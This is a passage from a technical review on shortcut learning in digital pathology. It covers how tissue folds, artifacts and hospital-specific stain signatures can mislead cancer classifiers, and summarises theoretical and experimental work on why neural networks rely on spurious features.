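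Blur mostly caused missed tumors rather than false alarms. The missed patches typically contained very little tumor, or tumor that closely resembled normal glands. Heat maps showed that roughly the same image areas most influenced the network before and after blurring, so it seems to have lost detail in the relevant areas rather than switched to different evidence.

The false alarms included benign patches with retraction artifacts, which are gaps that open when tissue shrinks during preparation. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues note that these gaps are common in tumor tissue. A network could therefore learn to use them as a shortcut for detecting cancer, but their test did not show whether this network did.

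Threads and dust mainly hid features that the network would otherwise have used. Simulated stretching of the tissue changed which areas influenced the network and produced the most false alarms. A real fold hides some tissue and also adds dark, crowded texture, so it could cause either kind of error.

### Tests from 2026

Most of the programs in these older tests predate pathology foundation models, which learn from far more slides and so might cope better with artifacts. The 2026 results are mixed, and none isolates the effect of folds.

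Parreño Centeno and colleagues tested a program built on CONCH v1.5, a pathology foundation model. Its task was to outline tumor and the supporting tissue around it, called stroma, in breast cancer images. They cut real artifacts, including folds, out of other slides and pasted them onto 288 test images until they covered about 30 percent of each. They measured accuracy with the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × (overlap of predicted and true area) / (predicted area + true area)

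A score of 1 means a perfect outline and 0 means no overlap. The average score for tumor and stroma fell from 0.914 on the original images to 0.836 on the altered ones. The loss is modest given how much of each image the artifacts covered. The test was also demanding because pasting an artifact over tissue did not change the correct outline, so the program had to infer what lay underneath.

Further experiments suggest that the artifacts' appearance mattered, not just the loss of visible tissue. Training on images with other pasted artifacts raised the score on the altered images to 0.896. Blanking out areas of the same shape in the training images raised it only to 0.852, and pasting in pieces of clean tissue raised it to 0.844, although those pieces tended to be smaller. Training with artifacts helped about as much when Parreño Centeno and colleagues left the foundation model unchanged and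 trained only the small network on top of it. The foundation model's features apparently already contained much of the information needed to handle artifacts, and the small network had to learn to use it.

They also tested whether removing artifacts before classifying whole slides helps. For lymph node slides with and without breast cancer, they measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen cancer slide higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. With randomly chosen patches, the AUROC was 0.758. Excluding patches with more than 10 or 20 percent artifact made no clear difference, and excluding those with more than 0.1 percent lowered the AUROC by 0.047. Excluding patches that were mostly empty background raised it to 0.839.

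Artifacts could still be harmful. A filter that removes only artifacts keeps patches of empty glass, so useless background can make up a larger share of what remains. This may be why the strictest filter did harm. The artifact filter also missed some scanner marks because the quality-control program had classified them as background.

In a second task, distinguishing lung cancer from normal tissue, they trained networks on equal numbers of patches with different limits on artifacts. All the networks then classified the same artifact-free patches:

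| Artifacts allowed in training patches | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.4% |
| Up to 1% of the patch | 89.2% |
| Up to 5% of the patch | 89.2% |
| No limit | 88.0% |

These differences are small, and the test patches came from only ten patients. The networks also differed in the types of error they made. Those trained without artifacts recognized cancer and normal patches about equally well, while those trained with some artifacts were 9 to 13 percentage points better at recognizing cancer patches than normal ones.

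This pattern could arise if artifacts were more common on normal tissue in the training set, because a network could then learn to treat artifacts as a sign of normal tissue and clean patches as a sign of cancer. Chance is at least as good an explanation, since there were so few patients and results varied by several points between training runs. Counting the artifacts in the training patches by diagnosis would be an easy first check.

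In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with two older networks under eleven kinds of image change, including noise, compression, altered stain, blur, rotation and cropping, but apparently not folds. For each change, they used software to search for the most damaging version within a set limit. They then averaged the AUROC across limits from mild to severe.

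The foundation models were generally more robust than the older networks. Larger models were more robust only up to about 300 to 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Noise, brightness changes and compression reduced performance the most, with average scores of about 0.4 to 0.6, which is close to guessing. Blur and geometric changes had much less effect, with average scores of about 0.8 to 1.0.

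This result can be consistent with the prostate test, where slight blur made the classifier miss 5 percent of tumor patches, because the AUROC depends only on how a classifier ranks images. If blur lowers every image's cancer score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, yet some tumors may fall below the cutoff for a positive result. A model can therefore do well on the benchmark and still miss cancers in blurred tissue. The benchmark is also weak evidence about folds, because it altered whole patches, whereas a fold can darken only part of a patch.

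### The missing evidence for a fold shortcut

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a diagnostic classifier with a fold shortcut, and none of the studies above tested for one. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because research on folds, including work by Babaie and Tizhoosh and by Koparir and colleagues, has mostly been about detecting and removing them. Researchers who remove folds before training have little reason to ask what a classifier would have learned from them. But a diagnostic network may well start out with features that distinguish folded from flat tissue, since Babaie and Tizhoosh detected folds using features from networks trained for other purposes.

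The decisive experiment would change the correlation and keep everything else the same. Researchers could build three training sets, each with 500 cancer slides, 500 benign slides and 500 folded slides in total:

| Training set | Folded cancer slides | Folded benign slides | Cramér's V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folds go with cancer | 450 | 50 | 0.8 |
| Folds go with benign | 50 | 450 | 0.8 |
| No correlation | 250 | 250 | 0 |

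They would train the same kind of network on each set, then test all three networks on pairs of images that show the same tissue with and without a fold. For each network, they would calculate

D = average cancer probability with the fold − average cancer probability without it

If folds only corrupt the image, D should be about the same for all three networks. If the networks learn a shortcut, D should be higher after training on folded cancers and lower after training on folded benign slides.

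Suppose D is +0.30 for the network trained on folded cancers, −0.20 for the one trained on folded benign slides and +0.05 for the one trained without a correlation. Half the difference between the first two values, 0.25, estimates the effect of the shortcut, and their average, +0.05, estimates the effect of corruption. This calculation assumes that the two effects add up. The network trained without a correlation provides a check, and its D of +0.05 agrees with the corruption estimate.

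Pasting a fold onto an image is an easy way to make a test pair, but a network might respond to the edges of the pasted area. Pasting unfolded tissue in the same shape would show whether it does. A technician could also cut two neighboring slices from the same tissue block and fold one on purpose. This should be feasible, since Weng and colleagues had a laboratory technician deliberately create artifacts for a test set of 318 slides. Neighboring slices are not identical, but the differences should average out over many pairs if the technician chooses at random which slice to fold.

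With a correlation of 0.8, a network would probably learn the shortcut, because folds are so easy to recognize. Repeating the experiment with correlations such as 0.1 or 0.2, which are more plausible for real slide collections, would be more informative. Even then, it would only show that a network can learn the shortcut under those conditions.

To document a fold shortcut in practice, researchers would need a real dataset in which folds are correlated with the diagnosis. They could train one network on a random selection of its slides and another on a selection in which folds and diagnosis are independent. The two selections should match in size, number of cancer slides, number of folded slides, and mix of hospitals. If a fold shifts the first network's predictions toward the diagnosis correlated with folds in the dataset, but does not shift the second network's predictions that way, the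 first network has learned a fold shortcut.

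## Why a classifier learns the fold and fails when the correlation reverses

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average error on the training slides. A fold that usually appears with cancer helps reduce that error, as a cancerous cell does, so even a perfect training procedure would use it. In the example below, a classifier that uses folds is 9 percentage points more accurate at its original hospital than one that ignores them, but 33 points less accurate where the correlation is reversed. Real networks may do worse, because training can give an easily detected feature more influence than its reliability justifies.

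### What training minimizes

Let y be +1 for a cancer slide and −1 for a benign one. A classifier computes a score f for each slide and predicts cancer if the score is positive. The usual measure of error on one slide is the log-loss:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−y·f))

A score of 0, which favors neither answer, costs 0.69. A score of 3 costs only 0.05 if the slide shows cancer but 3.05 if it is benign. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimize the average loss over all n training slides:

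average loss = (1/n) · Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ·fᵢ))

Classifiers are normally trained by empirical risk minimization, which minimizes average error on the training data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) contrast average error with worst-group error, the error on the group where the model does worst, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Empirical risk minimization does not directly reduce worst-group error.

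Nothing in the formula refers to tissue, disease or causes. Let s be +1 for a slide with a fold and −1 for a slide without one, and suppose a training step adds a small amount ε·s to every score. The average loss changes by about

−ε · average of (y · s · q)

where q is the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label. Before training, q is about 1/2 for every slide. If 90 percent of cancer slides and 10 percent of benign slides have folds, y·s is +1 on 90 percent of slides and −1 on the rest, so it averages 0.8. The step therefore lowers the loss by 0.4ε. The same calculation applies to cell nuclei, ink or a hospital's stain. Any feature that goes with the label lowers the loss, unless the classifier's existing score already accounts for what the feature adds.

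### The best rule for the training slides

In the second invented hospital, half of the slides show cancer, and folds appear on 90 percent of the cancer slides and 10 percent of the benign ones, which gives a Cramér's V of 0.8. Let m be a single number that summarizes the visible signs of disease on a slide. It follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of +1 for cancer slides and −1 for benign ones. Among slides with the same diagnosis, m is independent of folds, so cancer slides with folds look no more or less cancerous than those without.

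With unlimited training slides, the average loss is lowest when the score equals the log-odds of cancer, the logarithm of the probability of cancer divided by the probability of benign tissue. The labels are balanced, so only m and s contribute. The contribution of m comes from the ratio of the two normal curves:

[(m + 1)² − (m − 1)²] / 2 = 2m

A fold is nine times as common on cancer slides as on benign ones, so it adds ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. The absence of a fold subtracts the same amount. The best score is therefore

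f = 2m + 2.197s

This rule predicts cancer when m is above −1.099 on a folded slide, but only when m is above +1.099 on a flat one. The average cancer slide has an m of 1, so the rule would classify it as benign if it had no fold.

The accuracy in each group follows from Φ(t), the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. There are only two cases, because cancer and benign slides mirror each other:

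- Fold and label agree (folded cancer or flat benign tissue): Φ(1 + 1.099) = 98.2%
- Fold and label conflict (flat cancer or folded benign tissue): Φ(1 − 1.099) = 46.1%

At the training hospital, fold and label agree on 90 percent of slides, so the overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98.2 + 0.1 × 46.1 = 93.0 percent. Fold and label would agree on half of the slides if folds were independent of the diagnosis, and on 10 percent if the correlation were reversed.

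| Rule | Correlation holds | Folds independent of label | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fold only | 90.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Disease only | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Best rule for training data | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |

Accuracy within each group is the same at every hospital. Overall accuracy collapses because the kinds of slides the rule most often gets wrong now make up 90 percent of the total instead of 10 percent.

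Even at the training hospital, the best rule does worse than the disease-only rule on conflicting slides. Out of 1,000 slides there, it correctly classifies about 127 more of the 900 agreeing slides but about 38 fewer of the 100 conflicting ones. Training still favors the best rule because every slide counts equally. Judged by loss alone, the fold is a slightly better feature than the disease. The average loss is 0.33 for the best fold-only score, 0.36 for the best disease-only score and 0.18 for the two combined.

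Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found a collapse on real slides similar to the one in the invented numbers. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, they correlated cancer with the hospital of origin in training and reversed that correlation in the test.

### How the disease signal and the correlation change the result

If the mean of m is +d for cancer and −d for benign tissue, the best score becomes 2dm + 2.197s. Accuracy is Φ(d + 1.099/d) where fold and label agree and Φ(d − 1.099/d) where they conflict. A smaller d means that the disease is harder to see:

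| Mean of m | Disease only | Correlation holds | Folds independent | Correlation reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ±0.5 | 69.1% | 90.1% | 52.1% | 14.0% |
| ±1 | 84.1% | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |
| ±2 | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.1% | 93.3% |

When the signs of disease are faint, the classifier relies almost entirely on folds, yet it still scores 90 percent at the training hospital. Folds rarely change its answer when the signs are clear, and reversing the correlation then lowers its score by only a few points. The shortcut is therefore most dangerous in difficult diagnostic tasks, where developers are also most likely to welcome a high score.

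The difference is hard to see in the accuracy at the training hospital, which varies by less than 9 points across the three rows. Accuracy after a reversal varies by 79 points.

The strength of the correlation matters just as much. A Cramér's V of 0.8 is far above what seems plausible for folds in most real collections. Suppose that d is 1 again, but folds appear on 60 percent of cancer slides and 40 percent of benign ones, which makes V 0.2. The best rule now gives the fold a weight of only 0.405. Its accuracy is 84.6 percent where the correlation holds, 83.6 percent where folds are independent of cancer and 82.7 percent where the correlation is reversed. A classifier that used this correlation optimally would therefore lose little accuracy when it reversed. A correlation this weak can do serious harm only if training gives the fold much more weight than the data justify.

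### Features that are easy to detect

Geirhos and colleagues argued that networks learn whichever solution is easiest, and compared this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, which describes how speakers shorten words such as "airplane" to "plane." What is easy depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the loss and the method of minimizing it. For example, a convolutional network would have avoided the position shortcut in their experiment with stars and moons because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. This would not protect it against folds, because small filters can detect them anywhere in the image.

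Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* how extreme the preference for easy features can be. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the two classes. The simplest features need only one cutoff, for example when all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below. A feature is more complex if the classes alternate in five or seven bands. In one dataset, a simple feature and many complex ones each predicted the label perfectly.

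To find out which features the networks used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one set of features among the examples, which broke its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features, even when there were 249 of them, had no effect. Yet the networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy when the simple one was missing.

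The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks classified the pairs perfectly using only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In another test, the simple feature was only 95 percent reliable, while each complex feature was still perfect. The networks again used only the simple one and reached about 95 percent accuracy instead of 100. A rule that minimizes the true average loss would not ignore the perfect features. This test shows that relying on the simple feature can reduce accuracy, which the earlier test could not show because a second perfect feature adds nothing to accuracy on similar data.

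Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, measured this excess directly. They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. As in the fold example, the best possible rule for their data often uses the shortcut to some extent. They therefore counted only the reliance beyond that:

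shortcut bias = network's reliance on the shortcut − best rule's reliance on the shortcut

In experiments on artificial data, the core feature indicated the correct label 90 percent of the time. Amplifying the shortcut's signal in the input made it more available to the network. Networks relied more on the amplified shortcut when the two features were equally predictive and, with enough amplification, even when the shortcut was less predictive. In one example, the bias toward the shortcut was 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding layers to the network increased the bias, and so did nonlinear units, which let a network learn more than weighted sums of its inputs.

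Size can have the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors indicated the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too heavily on the circle's color, even if the square's color predicted the label more accurately.

Folds are probably highly available, because color alone distinguishes many of them from flat tissue and they can fill much of a patch. Recognizing a tumor may require the shapes of nuclei and the arrangement of glands. Kömen and colleagues similarly suggest, to explain their own result, that staining or tissue thickness may be more available to a network than changes in the cells. Whether a fold is the easier feature probably depends on the diagnosis, because some tumors also stand out as dark, crowded areas. Nobody has measured the availability of folds and tumors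 on the same slides.

### Early learning slows down the rest

An easy feature can also slow the learning of other features. Each slide's effect on the next training step is proportional to q, the probability that the classifier currently gives to the wrong label, so slides it already gets right have little effect.

In the fold example, q starts at 0.5 for every slide. Suppose the network learns the fold first and gives it the best weight for a fold-only rule. Then q falls to 0.1 on the 90 percent of slides where fold and label agree, and rises to 0.9 on the others. Its average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The pull toward using m is proportional to this average, so it is 64 percent weaker than at the start, although m is just as informative. Researchers call this gradient starvation, because the gradient is the direction in which each training step changes the weights.

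In this simple example, starvation only delays learning. The average loss has a single minimum, so training eventually reaches 2m + 2.197s. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and developers often stop training them early.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that the delay can be extremely long even in a simple model. They studied tasks in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so a classifier can classify every example correctly without the shortcut. Let p be the share of training examples in which shortcut and label agree. The first training steps increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is 0.8 when p is 0.9. Later steps should remove this weight, but they are tiny because the loss on most examples is already tiny by then.

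Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, in datasets where the ideal classifier would ignore the shortcut, the shortcut's influence relative to the core feature shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the training time. Halving the influence that remains after 1,000 units of time would therefore require training for about 1,000,000 units. The influence shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger, and the problem disappears when there is no correlation.

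They then isolated this effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a shortcut that agreed with the label in one copy and conflicted with it in the other. They duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the conflicting ones by 10 to 1. Duplication does not change which boundaries separate the classes, yet networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut than networks trained on the balanced one. Since both sets contained the same images apart from duplicates, the extra reliance must have come from how training proceeded.

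### Too few conflicting slides

A classifier that relies on folds is penalized only on slides that break the correlation, such as flat cancers and folded benign tissue. If there are few of these slides, a large network can memorize them and keep using the shortcut for the rest.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a network would have to memorize. Of 1,000 slides in the fold example, a network that uses only folds misclassifies 100 and must memorize those to fit the training data perfectly. A network that uses only m misclassifies about 159, because the signs of disease are sometimes misleading. If training favors solutions that memorize as little as possible, it will favor the fold, even though memorizing 50 flat cancers doesn't help the network recognize another flat cancer.

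To test this idea, they generated 3,000 examples in which the shortcut and label agreed 90 percent of the time and the core features were much noisier than the shortcut. They varied model size and gave extra weight to the examples where shortcut and label disagreed. The best model was too small to fit all the training data and had a worst-group error of 28.5 percent. Very large models fitted every training example, but their worst-group error on new data was about 55 percent, even though their average error was lower. The difference appeared only when the correlation was strong and the shortcut was clear enough compared with the core features.

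Results were similar for photographs. When networks were trained to recognize blond hair on images where most of the blond people were women, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent and the largest networks had more than 60 percent. Using a smaller network is not enough on its own, because small models also did badly without the extra weight on conflicting examples.

This explanation applies most naturally when the core feature is noisy, but networks also use shortcuts when the core feature predicts the label perfectly. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to the size of the weights. On real images, they found that a classifier using only core features needs larger weights to separate many examples than to separate a few. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority of examples, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and the core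 features only for the small group where the two conflict. Training by small steps tends toward the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin, so it favors this combination of shortcut and core features.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input was the correct label. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90 percent of the time but was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. They then tested the model on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time, the same reversal as in the fold example.

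The model could have been 100 percent accurate on both the training and test sets by using the one perfect input. It reached 100 percent on the training set but stayed below 40 percent on the test set, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. On test examples where the shortcut conflicted with the label, it was right only about 30 percent of the time. The model had used the shortcut for most training examples and fitted the conflicting ones with the noise, whose random values identified individual examples.

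The classifier learns the fold largely because the shortcut has a large scale. An input that is ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so a solution with small weights will rely on it. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so this can happen without the very large models that Sagawa and colleagues studied.

The result seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found little shortcut bias in linear models. The results probably differ because of noise. Hermann and colleagues built their linear models' inputs only from the core feature and the shortcut, so the models had no incidental detail to use for memorizing conflicting examples. Slides contain plenty of such detail, which makes the setup of Puli and colleagues more realistic in this respect, though it is less realistic in giving the model a perfect sign of disease as a ready-made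 input.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Puli and colleagues blame the tendency toward large margins, and they showed that alternative losses that keep the margins even make models rely less on shortcuts. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that large margins cannot be the whole explanation. They used the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a mathematical description of how a training step on one image changes a network's output on others. It divides what the network learns into components, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. The remaining error in a component shrinks over time t as

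e^(−η·λ·t)

where η is the learning rate, so a component with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn. In linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that components for large clusters of similar images have large eigenvalues. If most of the training images share a shortcut, the shortcut defines the largest clusters and the network learns it first.

They also found that the shortcut keeps its advantage after training has finished. In a simplified case, where the clusters lie in unrelated directions, the final weight w of a cluster is

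w = π·L / (v + π·L²)

where π is the cluster's share of the images, L is its distance from the origin and v is the average variation within clusters. Suppose that L and v are both 1. A cluster with 45 percent of the images, the share of folded cancers in the fold example, gets a weight of 0.31. One with 5 percent, the share of flat cancers, gets 0.05. If there were almost no variation within clusters, both weights would be close to 1. The imbalance therefore needs both unequal groups and varied images, and tissue slides vary a great deal.

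The result comes from a different loss, squared error, and from networks much simpler than those that classify slides. Lim and colleagues showed that a shortcut can still dominate when training limits the margins. They found similar patterns in ResNet-18 on several image collections, where the shortcuts were less predictive but more available than the core features. In the collections they built or balanced to contain a shortcut, the shortcut matched the label about 95 percent of the time.

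In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) examined a penalty on large weights, a standard precaution against overfitting. They analyzed linear models in which the label depends only on core features and noise, while a second set of features is correlated with the core features. To measure reliance on the second set, they replaced each example's core features with unrelated ones and checked whether the output still followed the original label. For folds, this would mean placing a cancer slide's fold on randomly chosen tissue.

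With more examples than inputs, the models learned a spurious correlation on average only when the penalty was applied, because it made them spread their weight over all the features that correlated with the label. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under certain conditions, the penalty strength with the lowest error on similar test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious features. A developer who tunes the penalty on a random split could therefore increase the reliance on folds while improving the test score. A very strong penalty reduces the reliance again, but only because it shrinks all of the model's outputs.

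They also proved that a certain type of very large model behaves as if it had such a penalty even when the developer adds none. Simpler spurious features had more influence, as Shah and colleagues also found. A feature is simple here if it varies in only a few consistent ways, as a blue background does and a dark band of doubled tissue might.

These theories differ on the main cause, and several causes probably operate at once. In all of them, a stronger correlation makes the problem worse. Most of the experiments used shortcuts that matched the label at least 90 percent of the time, which corresponds to a V of 0.8 or more for balanced data. These results make it likely that a network would over-rely on folds that were this closely tied to cancer. They are much weaker evidence about a V of 0.1 or 0.2, where a fold-based rule would be wrong on 40 to 45 percent of the training data.

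### When a lasting correlation is legitimate evidence

A developer could defend using folds as evidence if folds really do go with cancer. Doctors often use indirect evidence, such as a patient's age. Age can't establish whether a particular lump is cancerous, but it changes how likely cancer is, and ignoring it would make diagnoses worse. Bombari and Mondelli make the same point about photographs of boats, where a blue background helps to identify the boat as long as boats in new photographs also tend to have blue backgrounds.

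Some definitions of shortcuts support the objection. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns software that predicts which algorithm will best solve a problem, calls a feature spurious if it adds information about the answer in training but not in use. If folds continued to add information at every hospital that used the classifier, they would not be spurious by this definition, but they would still be spurious by the definition used so far, which covers any feature that is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way.

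The first definition also leaves out some clear failures. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, even in training, the shortcut added no information to an input that already predicted the label perfectly. After a reversal, folds would still help predict the diagnosis, but in the opposite direction. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition. The practical question is whether using the feature will improve diagnoses where the classifier will be used.

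In the fold example, if fold and label agree on a fraction *a* of the slides at a new hospital, the rule that is most accurate in training has an accuracy of 46.1 + 52.1*a* percent there. This exceeds the disease-only rule's 84.1 percent when *a* is above 0.73, so the correlation can weaken somewhat and still help on average. The objection is right if folds add information beyond the visible signs of disease, if there is good reason to expect the correlation to stay above the break-even point, and if the extra errors on conflicting slides are acceptable.

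Folds will rarely meet the second condition. Age is linked to cancer through biology, which is much the same across hospitals. Folds depend largely on how a laboratory cuts and selects its slides, and the laboratory can change those practices in a week without telling the classifier's developer. A correlation might last for years within one laboratory, but a high score there gives no reason to expect a high score elsewhere.

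A correlation can also hold throughout the archive but be missing when the classifier is in use. Lin and colleagues give an example from fetal ultrasound. Stored images often contain text and measurement marks that the examiner added after finding the right view. A program that outlines organs during a live scan has to work before those marks exist. When Lin and colleagues digitally removed the marks from test images, the program's average Dice score for the fetal head fell from 0.77 to 0.71.

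Something similar could happen with folds if a laboratory started to recut every folded slide before running the classifier. This would improve the slides but make the classifier in the fold example more dangerous, because it would treat every flat slide as probably benign. It would correctly classify 98.2 percent of benign slides and miss 53.9 percent of cancers.

Even in the best case for using folds, where the correlation comes from the type of specimen and could persist at many hospitals, giving the classifier the specimen type directly would be more reliable than having it infer the type from a fold. The laboratory already knows the type, a developer could adjust its weight for each hospital, and a pathologist could see that the classifier had used it. If the classifier infers the type from folds unnoticed, a pathologist who also takes specimen type into account may count the same evidence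 twice.

The condition about extra errors is the hardest to satisfy, even if the correlation never changes. In the fold example, patients whose cancer lies flat on the glass have a 46.1 percent chance of a correct result if the classifier uses folds, compared with 84.1 percent if it ignores them. The disease is as visible in their tissue as in anyone else's. A developer might defend this tradeoff for a feature that reflects a patient's risk, but it is difficult to defend for one that depends on how a technician laid down the slice.

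## Artifact shortcuts documented in digital pathology

The best-documented artifact shortcut in pathology is the center signature, which lets a network recognize the laboratory that made a slide. Experiments show that classifiers use it when it correlates with the label. Pen marks, image compression and the amount of tissue in a patch can also correlate with the label, but there is weaker evidence that trained classifiers have relied on them. None of the studies isolates folds, though folds may be part of the center signature.

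### Hospitals as a shortcut in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The first large demonstration used TCGA, whose tumor slides come from many hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer and trained networks to identify the hospital that had supplied each slide. The average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across cancer types.

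Differences between the hospitals' patients explain little of this. A network given only clinical information, such as age and tumor stage, had an average AUROC of 0.623. Color differences explain more, but they are hard to remove. Howard and colleagues tried several kinds of stain normalization, which adjusts the colors of all slides to a common standard, and the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 with each. They also added an artificial stain defect to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital. A network picked out the altered slides perfectly, and its AUROC was still at least 0.934 after normalization.

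In TCGA, a patient's hospital is often correlated with what a classifier is supposed to predict. Among the breast cancer patients, for example, ancestry, hormone receptor status and three-year outcomes differed significantly between hospitals.

Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumors, and tested them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from the same hospital could appear in both the training and test sets. In "preserved-site" cross-validation, all of a hospital's slides stayed together, so the test slides always came from hospitals absent from the training set. The networks could predict 56 of the characteristics under ordinary cross-validation. Under preserved-site cross-validation, the AUROC fell for 51 of these, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of them.

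The average decline across all 58 characteristics was only 0.069, but some were much larger:

| Predicted characteristic | AUROC, hospitals shared | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic ancestry (breast cancer) | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation (head and neck cancer) | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion, a joining of two genes (squamous lung cancer) | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucus-producing tumor type (colorectal cancer) | 0.788 | 0.712 |

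Values below 0.5 are worse than guessing. Some of the genetic changes in the study are rare, so chance may have contributed to the largest declines.

A lower score at unfamiliar hospitals doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, because slides from a new hospital look different, and that alone can cause errors. Howard and colleagues also point out that keeping hospitals apart can hide a real biological link if it exists at only one of them.

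The results for the University of Chicago are more direct evidence. It was the only hospital in the breast cancer collection where most patients had African ancestry. Networks whose training data included other Chicago slides were more likely to falsely predict African ancestry for Chicago patients than networks trained without them. A network that had learned to associate Chicago's stain with African ancestry would be expected to make this error. The comparison included only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

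### The hospital in foundation models

Howard and colleagues trained a separate network for each task. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* that pathology foundation models still encode the center signature strongly, despite their larger training sets.

In one study, researchers passed 2,000 TCGA patches, from five types of cancer and five centers, through ten foundation models. A simple classifier trained on the resulting features identified the center with 93 to 99 percent accuracy, but the type of cancer with only 69 to 83 percent. The researchers had selected the patches by eye and left out anomalies, which probably excluded most folds. If so, the center signature is strong even without folds.

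To compare the models, they introduced the robustness index. It measures whether the patches that a model represents as similar tend to share a disease or a center. For each patch, they found the 50 other patches with the most similar features, which they call its nearest neighbors. They counted how many of these showed the same type of cancer and how many came from the same center. A neighbor that matched in both respects counted toward both totals. They then added up the counts for all patches and divided one total by the other:

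R = (neighbors with the same type of cancer) / (neighbors from the same center)

Suppose a colon cancer patch has 30 neighbors that also show colon cancer and 40 that come from its own center. If the other patches have similar counts, R is 30/40, or 0.75. This is close to the 0.74 that de Jong and colleagues measured for the model Phikon-v2. Only one model, Virchow2, had an R above 1, at 1.2.

A model with an index of 1 can still encode the center strongly. The dataset contained 100 patches for each of 20 combinations of cancer type and center. If a model grouped patches purely by cancer type, about a quarter of each patch's neighbors would still come from the same center by chance, and R would be about 4. Grouping purely by center would give an R of about 0.25. Random features would give about 1, because two randomly chosen patches are as likely to share a cancer type as a center. A model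 that separated both cancer types and centers perfectly would also give about 1. An index of 1.2 is therefore compatible with a strong center signature, and the simple classifier identified the center from Virchow2's features, which scored 1.2, with 96 percent accuracy.

The researchers also examined how the center contributes to errors. They used a classifier that assigns each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbors, and looked at the neighbors that led it to a wrong answer. Breast and colon cancer patches came from all five centers, so if the center didn't matter, 20 percent of these misleading neighbors should come from the patch's own center. With Phikon-v2, more than 95 percent of the closest misleading neighbors did.

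These errors occurred because the center affected the model's measure of similarity more than the disease did. They are not quite shortcut learning, since the center did not predict whether a patch showed breast or colon cancer.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) developed this approach into PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. They found robustness deficits in all 20 foundation models they tested. The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, the models' features could be used to predict which hospital a slide came from, with 88 to 98 percent accuracy.

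PathoROB uses a later version of the robustness index, on which 1 means full robustness, so its values are not comparable with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB, and that those trained on more data tended to score higher. Additional training after a model's release can also raise its index, as it did for every model in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026).

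BIFOLD also describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. One example can't show how common such errors are, and most hospitals contribute both healthy and cancerous tissue. To measure how much this shortcut harms diagnosis, researchers need to control how strongly the hospital is correlated with the diagnosis.

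### Deliberately correlated hospitals

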